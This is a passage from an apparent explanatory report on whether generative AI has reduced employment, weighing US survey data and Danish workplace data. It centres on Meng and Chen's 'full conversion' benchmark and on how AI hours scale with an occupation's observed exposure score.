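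Some evidence suggests that AI is a cause. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least where they use it least. But states with heavy AI use also tend to have other things in common, and the Danish comparison of workplaces is evidence against AI as a cause. AI probably explains part of the decline in young workers' employment in the United States, but none of these studies can show how much.

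### Could all the time saved have become lost jobs?

The studies that found little change could still have missed job losses from AI. Meng and Chen asked how large those losses could have been.

Meng and Chen started with the time that AI saves. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2%. Each hour of AI use therefore saved about 0.36 of an hour. If employers had turned all of this saving into lower employment, an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would have lost about 3.6% of its employment. Meng and Chen call this extreme case full conversion and use it as a benchmark.

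They then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations had grown about 1.3% more than in the others. But the CPS covers only a sample of households, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.0% less growth to 7.6% more. Full conversion would have produced a shortfall of roughly 4.6%, just inside that range.

Meng and Chen express the same result per unit of AI time. The largest employment response that fits the data is 0.39, slightly above the benchmark of 0.36. An occupation whose workers did 10% of their work with AI could have lost up to 3.9% of its employment without the comparison detecting it. AI use is still so limited that, even under the most pessimistic assumption, the expected effect would be about the size of the survey's margin of error.

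The data do not rule out full conversion, but they do not show that it happened either. The best estimate has the opposite sign, and the data fit equally well with no job losses. The result is also close. In an earlier calculation, one version of the comparison ruled out full conversion, but it no longer did once the researchers ran many more simulations.

Two other comparisons could not rule out full conversion either. One used the CPS but grouped occupations differently, and its upper limit was 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35. The other covered 686 occupations in the BLS's survey of employers from May 2022 to May 2025. Employment growth was 0.7% lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in observed exposure, with a confidence interval from 2.2% lower to 0.8% higher. Full conversion would have made it about 1.2 to 1.4% lower.

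That last estimate compares occupations within the same broad group, such as one kind of office job with another. Without this restriction, growth was 2.7% lower, a difference clearly distinct from zero. But growth had already been 1.6% lower between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so most of the apparent effect may be an older trend.

Danish data may set a tighter limit. Using Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workplaces, Meng and Chen calculate that job losses among young workers could equal at most about 34 to 43% of the time saved. This assumes that everyone who uses AI saves the same proportion of time and that only young workers lose jobs. Despite the similar numbers, the Danish limit is a different kind of measure from the American limit of 0.39, because 100% on the Danish measure would mean that job losses equaled all the time saved.

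### Do AI hours rise in proportion to exposure?

The American calculations depend on an assumption much like the proportional rule. Meng and Chen assume that hours of AI use are proportional to observed exposure, Anthropic's usage score. Workers in an occupation with twice the score would then spend twice the share of their time using AI, and workers in an occupation with a score of zero would not use it at all.

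They checked this against workers' reports of their AI hours in 22 broad occupational groups. They measured the relationship as a slope, where 1 means that hours are proportional to the score and 0 means that every group uses AI equally. The estimate was 0.23. If AI accounts for 5% of working hours on average, the two slopes imply:

| Observed exposure | AI hours with a slope of 1 | AI hours with a slope of 0.23 |
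|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 3.9% |
| Average | 5% | 5% |
| Twice the average | 10% | 6.2% |

A lower slope makes the employment comparisons even less informative about what AI does to jobs, because exposed and unexposed occupations would then use AI for more similar amounts of time. With a slope of 0.23, the upper limit on the employment response would rise from 0.39 to about 1.7, nearly five times the benchmark. The slope would have to be above 1.10 to rule out full conversion. That is impossible if the average stays the same, because occupations with a score of zero would then have negative AI hours.

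The slope also matters for dividing job losses among occupations. If each occupation's rate of loss were proportional to its AI hours, actual rates would vary only 0.23 times as much as the rates predicted from observed exposure. Weighting by observed exposure is more accurate than giving every occupation the same rate of loss only if that number is above 0.5, so the equal rate would be more accurate in this case.

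Meng and Chen rightly call the slope descriptive. With only 22 groups, the estimate is imprecise. Their two methods give confidence intervals of −0.09 to 0.56 and 0.04 to 0.42, which both exclude 1, although the wider one includes values above 0.5. The relationship across broad groups may also differ from the one across detailed occupations. For example, office workers as a whole could use AI only a little more than sales workers, while those in some office occupations use it far more than those in others.

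The hours are also reported by workers, so they miss AI that runs without them, as in the earlier call centre example. Observed exposure fully counts this automated use, which is probably the kind most likely to eliminate jobs, so job losses could follow the score more closely than workers' AI hours do.
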